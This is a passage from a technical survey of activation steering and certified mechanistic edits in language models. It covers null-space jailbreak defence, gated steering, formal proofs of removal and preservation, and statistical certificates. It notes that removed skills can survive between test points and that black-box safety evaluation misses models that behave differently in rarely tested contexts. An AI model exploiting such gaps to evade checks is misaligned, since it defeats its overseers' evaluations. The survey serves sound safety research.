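For example, suppose the benign states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) leave only the third direction free, and a malicious prompt has state (1, 0, 2). D can map a third entry of 2 to v and give the first two entries zero weight. A new benign prompt with state (1, 1, 0.1) then receives 5% of v. The protection is exact for the sampled states and their linear combinations, but only approximate for other states.

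The method also needs some free directions. If there are more samples than dimensions, the benign states will usually span the whole space, and the projection has to keep directions in which their components are small but not zero. If there are fewer, a malicious prompt whose state is a combination of benign states receives no edit. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that also take images.

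*Angular Steering* (2025) instead limits the edit to a two-dimensional plane, within which it rotates the state. Any readout perpendicular to that plane stays fixed. Rotation also preserves the length of the state, so these readouts keep their values after RMSNorm, unlike r in the earlier example. Readouts with a component in the plane can still change.

### Gates

A gate decides when to apply an edit. The simplest kind adds nothing while a readout is high enough. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) combines such a gate with the shortest possible edit. If r(h) = w · h + b measures how well the text is grounded in the image and τ is the lowest acceptable value, then

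δ = max(τ − r(h), 0) w / ‖w‖²

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With w = (0, 1, 1), b = 0 and h = (2, 1, 0), the readout is 1. A threshold of 1.5 gives the edit (0, 0.25, 0.25), and any threshold up to 1 gives no edit. The edit is never longer than the shortfall divided by ‖w‖, which also caps its effect on other linear readouts.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a classifier to existing steering methods. At each layer, the classifier estimates the probability p(h) that a token's state comes from unwanted text. The method multiplies the edit by this probability, changing it from αv to p(h)αv. They trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For each steering method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxic text without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy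 on general knowledge by more than 3%. The table shows the toxicity scores.

| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive vector | Same vector with the gate | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 16.3% |

The gate helped because the models could tolerate stronger steering when it acted mainly on toxic text. AlphaSteer may have been at a disadvantage because it has to learn a whole matrix from the same small dataset.

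In a demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas. Without the gate, the edit turned a fairy tale about an old man and two sons into a programming question, but with it the story continued normally, even at twice the strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, however, the gated model wrote about a text file, so the gate did not make the edit any less disruptive where it applied.

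This kind of gate never closes completely, because a logistic classifier's output, p, is always above zero. A token with p = 0.02 receives 2% of the edit. If the classifier cannot separate the two kinds of text, p stays near 0.5, and every token receives about half the edit.

FlipDir, Jung and colleagues' method for restoring answers flipped by altered images, uses a gate to control when it edits the model's hidden state. The gate opens when the margin, the gap between the model's top two probabilities, falls below 0.3, and closes only when the margin rises above 0.7. While the gate is open, FlipDir shrinks the part of the hidden state that lies in an eight-dimensional subspace associated with flipped answers. The model first runs without the edit to find the margin, then runs again from the edited layer if the gate is open, which adds about 8% to the computation on average.

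The gate scored 1.5 to 9.0 points higher than editing at every step in all six comparisons, on a combined measure of restoring flipped answers and preserving the others. But a small margin means the model is undecided, and its answer may still be right. On unaltered images, which needed no edit, the models kept only 70% to 94% of their original answers across the 18 combinations of model, dataset and type of alteration.

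## Can the effect of an edit be proved for every input in a region?

A limit calculated at one hidden state may not hold at another, because a different prompt can leave the protected decision with a smaller margin. A proof for every input in a region must cover every hidden state those inputs can produce, so it has to account for the layers before the edit as well as those after it.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved an exact limit at the final hidden state for a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an edit may change each entry of that state by up to ε, and no normalisation follows. The selected option i stays ahead of a rival j exactly when

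ε < (i's lead over j) / (sum of the absolute entries of wᵢ − wⱼ)

In the earlier three-option example, A leads B by 2, with a sum of 3, and leads C by 3, with a sum of 4. A therefore remains the top option under any edit that changes every entry by less than 2/3.

Somani applied this formula to a rebuilt model about the size of GPT-2 small, whose task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed LayerNorm, replaced an attention head with a short program and kept a circuit of three connections. The smallest limit across 1,280 prompts was 0.01515. The proof covers every edit to the final state smaller than that, but only for the rebuilt model and those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside them.

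### Removal, preservation and certified radius

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove claims about whole regions of inputs. Their simplest networks take a few numbers between 0 and 1 and have one output per skill. A skill is present on an input if its output is positive. A region is a box, such as all inputs whose second number is between 0.6 and 1. They define three terms:

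- Removal of skill A means that A's output was positive throughout the region before the edit and is zero or negative throughout it afterwards.
- Preservation of skill B means that, after the edit, B's output is still positive throughout the region where B should respond and still zero or negative throughout the region where it should not.
- The certified radius of a claim is how far its region can grow on every side, within the permitted inputs, before the claim fails.

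For example, the output ReLU(0.5 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, is positive for every x from 0 to 0.2. The region can extend by another 0.3 before it reaches 0.5, where the output becomes 0, so the certified radius is 0.3. A solver can find this radius by bisection, which takes at most 12 queries to locate a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

The radius depends on where the researcher draws the region. In one toy network, skill B should respond when the second input exceeds 0.5, and the region began at 0.6. After an ablation, the radius was 0.0961, so the proof covered values of the second input down to 0.5039. A network that follows the rule could not have a radius above 0.1, the distance from 0.6 to the threshold.

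### A skill that survives between the tests

Uddin and colleagues proved that no finite set of tests can certify removal if the tester follows a deterministic procedure and sees only the model's outputs. For any list of test inputs, they build a network that passes every test but keeps the skill:

1. Take the first number of each test input. These values leave a gap somewhere, so choose c and w such that none of them lies between c − w and c + w.
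2. Add three neurons that together contribute a narrow tent to A's output: β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]. The tent is zero outside the gap and rises to βw at its centre.
3. Lower A's output by βw/2 everywhere.
4. Give skill A a main pathway strong enough to outweigh that reduction, and let the edit ablate this pathway.

The original network has the skill wherever it should. After the edit, A's output is negative at every test input but positive within w/2 of c. Suppose the test inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, with c = 0.55, w = 0.04 and β = 100. The output is −2 at every test input and +2 at 0.55, and the network keeps the skill between 0.53 and 0.57. A narrower tent can make this interval as small as desired.

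Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. Suppose a deterministic procedure approves a correctly edited network after a finite number of queries. We can add a tent that is zero at every queried input and tall enough to restore the skill at some other input. The altered network gives the same outputs for those queries, so the procedure makes the same queries and wrongly approves it. The procedure can avoid such mistakes only by never approving any edit.

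The proof relies on very steep tent-shaped peaks in the output between tested points. If the tester knew that the output's slope could not exceed 20, readings of −2 at points 0.1 apart would prove removal between them, because the output could rise by only 1, to −1, before the midpoint. But a finite set of outputs cannot establish such a limit, so the tester has to derive it from the weights or assume it.

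Uddin and colleagues also looked for surviving skills in ordinary trained networks, training 80 networks for each number of inputs from two to five. They found no cases with two or three inputs, but three among the 160 networks with four or five. In all three, the edit passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, yet a solver found an input on which skill A survived. Two million more random inputs also missed the regions where skill A survived, so with 95% confidence, each region occupies less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

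### Randomised and white-box tests

The theorem does not cover randomised tests. If a skill survives on a fraction q of the region, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, 1,000 tests have about a 99.85% chance of missing it. Random testing therefore cannot show that the skill is gone from the whole region. But passing many random tests is evidence that surviving inputs are rare, so Uddin and colleagues go too far when they write that passing a test suite is not evidence of removal. That rarity offers little protection if an attacker searches for the surviving inputs instead of drawing inputs at random.

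*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives related limits for models that behave differently in contexts that rarely arise during testing. Its lower bounds on error apply to both passive sampling and adaptive queries. White-box probing, which examines the model's internals, can avoid these limits. Uddin and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover white-box methods, including their own solver, which works from the weights.

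### Steering and ablation with one hidden layer

Uddin and colleagues also proved how steering and ablation differ in a network with one hidden layer. B's output there is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons:

output_B = Σⱼ W_Bⱼ ReLU(zⱼ) + bias

where zⱼ is the input to neuron j. Ablation sets chosen neurons to zero, while steering adds αvⱼ to each zⱼ. A neuron that is on passes this change to the output, and a neuron that is off passes nothing. B's output therefore changes by

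α × (sum of W_Bⱼvⱼ over the neurons that are on)

until the first steered neuron switches on or off. If B's output gives every steered neuron a weight of zero, it doesn't change at any strength.

Suppose output_B = ReLU(z₁) − 2ReLU(z₂), with z = (3, −1) and v = (−0.5, 0.5). The output starts at 3 and falls by 0.5 per unit of α. At α = 2, the second neuron switches on, and the output then falls by 1.5 per unit. It reaches zero at α = 3.33.

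The effect on skill B depends on whether its output uses the edited neurons. Ablating a neuron that B needs would also damage B, and steering only neurons that B doesn't use is harmless to it. Pushing neurons down far enough gives the same network as ablating them, because their ReLU outputs are zero either way.

A skill removed by weak suppression can return when the suppression is made stronger. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose inputs are always 1, 2 and 3, output weights of 4, −4 and 2, and a bias of −1. The skill is present at first, with an output of 1. Lowering all three inputs by 1 removes it, lowering them by 2 brings it back, and lowering them by 3 removes it again.

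A difference-of-means vector usually affects many neurons, including some that B uses. In a toy network whose two skills were largely separate, ablation left B's certified radius at 0.0996. Steering with a difference-of-means vector reduced it to 0.0908 at strength 4 and 0.0656 at strength 16, a loss of about a third. The radius fell almost linearly with strength until preservation failed completely. The theorem doesn't predict this pattern, because it describes how the output changes on one input, not how the radius changes. Nobody has extended the result to deeper networks, where later layers can transform what remains of the edit.

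### Exact solvers and bound propagation

To prove a claim exactly, Uddin and colleagues use a solver to search the region for an input that violates it. The solver either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. It treats each ReLU as two linear cases, on and off, so n neurons can create up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Transformers add a choice of token at every position. To avoid checking each token separately, the researchers let the solver mix token embeddings in any proportion. This covers every real token sequence along with many impossible ones, so a proof still holds for the real ones.

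Solving time still rises quickly. For a transformer with one attention head, six tokens and eight numbers in each hidden state, the solver took 40 seconds to prove a claim about all token sequences. Allowing each embedding entry to vary by 0.005 raised this to 230 seconds. With 12 numbers in each state, the same query exceeded the five-minute limit. The solver also can't represent softmax or LayerNorm exactly, because they involve exponentials, square roots or division by variables.

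Bound propagation carries linear upper and lower limits through the network, layer by layer. Any claim it certifies is true, though it can miss some true claims. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 0. An exact solver checks both signs of x and gets 0 each time. Bound propagation might use (x + 1)/2 as the upper limit for the first neuron and x/2 as the lower limit for the second, which proves only that the difference is at most 0.5.

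*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that methods based on such linear limits usually certify a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification does. In Uddin and colleagues' toy network, the two approaches gave the same radii, including 0.0996 for preservation.

### Certified edits in small transformers

Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation to certify an edit to a two-layer transformer with softmax, LayerNorm, four attention heads and 64 numbers in each hidden state. They could not find a separate set of heads and neurons for skill A, so they blocked attention at particular positions instead. The proof allows 448 embedding entries to vary, about nine times as many as the exact solver could handle.

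They then used gradients to search for changes that would break each claim. The true radius lies between the largest radius they could prove and the smallest at which this search found such a change.

| Claim about the edited model | Certified radius | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A is absent | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B is preserved, one claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B is preserved, other claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

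The attack radii are about 3 to 10 times the certified ones. The model might remain safe well beyond the certified radius, or the attack may have missed a closer failure.

For a smaller transformer with simple threshold gates instead of softmax, the exact solver certified that ablation removed A up to a radius of 0.0156 and preserved B up to 0.0125. That proof covers every token sequence the model accepts. Ablation also had a substantial side effect, since it reduced B's radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125. Steering did worse, since no strength of the difference-of-means vector both removed A and preserved B.

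Removal does not always make an output independent of the forbidden information. Uddin and colleagues measured the largest change in A's output that changing only the relevant input could cause. In a toy network with entangled skills, the edit reduced this maximum from 63 to 10, although the solver had certified removal, because a later layer could still use the remaining variation. In the threshold-gate transformer, the maximum fell to exactly zero.

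### How much the proofs cover

These networks are tiny compared with the models in most steering experiments. Their skills also have exact definitions, such as detecting whether an input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real models usually have no such definition. A solver can't prove that a model never gives dangerous advice until someone specifies which outputs count as dangerous.

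The region may also exclude the inputs that matter most. In the softmax transformer, the smallest replacement of one token by another moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. The certified ball around one prompt therefore contains no other prompt, not even the same sentence with one word changed. The exact proof for the threshold-gate model covers all token sequences, but it relies on a much smaller model.

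### Certificates for average effects

Many patching experiments need only a reliable average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, certifies the mean effect of an intervention over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If researchers fix the number of runs n in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, the sample mean is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs.

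This guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop sampling when it looks favourable. To avoid this, Asiaee uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once. Researchers can also sample suspected failures more often, then reweight the scores so that the weighted average still estimates the mean over the original distribution.

In GPT-2 small, restoring 13 attention heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the logit difference on the task with two names. Asiaee could certify an average of at least 90% after 102 runs using intervals that adapt to the observed variance, while simpler intervals required 1,875 runs. The calculation caps recovery at 100%, so it doesn't show overshooting.

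Such a certificate covers randomised adaptive testing, which the impossibility theorem does not cover, but it is weaker because it concerns an average. A skill that survives on one input in a million would hardly affect that average. The result also depends on the chosen interventions. In an image classifier, the best compressed version matched the original in 99.0% of cases when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

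### Certificates for patches, edits and explanations

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend patching from a few sampled values to a continuous range. They run a proposed circuit on a fixed input and let the activations outside it take any values that inputs from a given region can produce. The circuit passes if its output always stays close to the full model's. In small vision models, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages passed. Searching with a verifier gave circuits of similar size that always passed, but it took from about three minutes to an hour and a half per circuit, compared with less than a second for the other method. The guarantee covers infinitely many patches, but only for a finite number of inputs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify the stability of circuit discovery,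 not the effect of an edit.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies edits to real language models, but only for recorded prompts. One edit shrank the output of a feed-forward block in TinyLlama to about a third. On 24 test prompts, the edited model refused three of the 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. The certificate records a maximum change of 4.26 in the hidden state at that block and 42.23 at the end of the network. These distances don't determine whether a behaviour has disappeared. Andric also proved a general bound from the blocks' Lipschitz constants, but the constants were in the hundreds of thousands, so the bound was far too loose to be useful.

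Uddin and colleagues describe their work as the first to certify the behavioural effect of a mechanistic edit over a region, though proofs about edited networks are older. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) changes a network's weights so that its outputs satisfy chosen constraints throughout a region. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur search for a small weight change that makes such a proof possible. Their method solved all 423 benchmark problems with a single required property, and they applied it to BERT sentiment classifiers by editing only the last layers. Both methods construct a new edit to meet a specification, whereas Uddin and colleagues check an ablation or steering vector that a researcher has already chosen.

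Synonyms can define a region that includes real changes of wording. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) collects the hidden states that a sentence produces when synonyms replace its words. It then proves an upper bound, across the whole region between those states, on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the model's actual hidden state. This matters for steering along autoencoder features because an explanation based on a poor reconstruction may not describe the model. Training with the verifier reduced the certified error at layer 6 of GPT-2 by about 90%.

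Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately, because verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. The proofs combine only if every state that one layer can produce lies within the region verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small.
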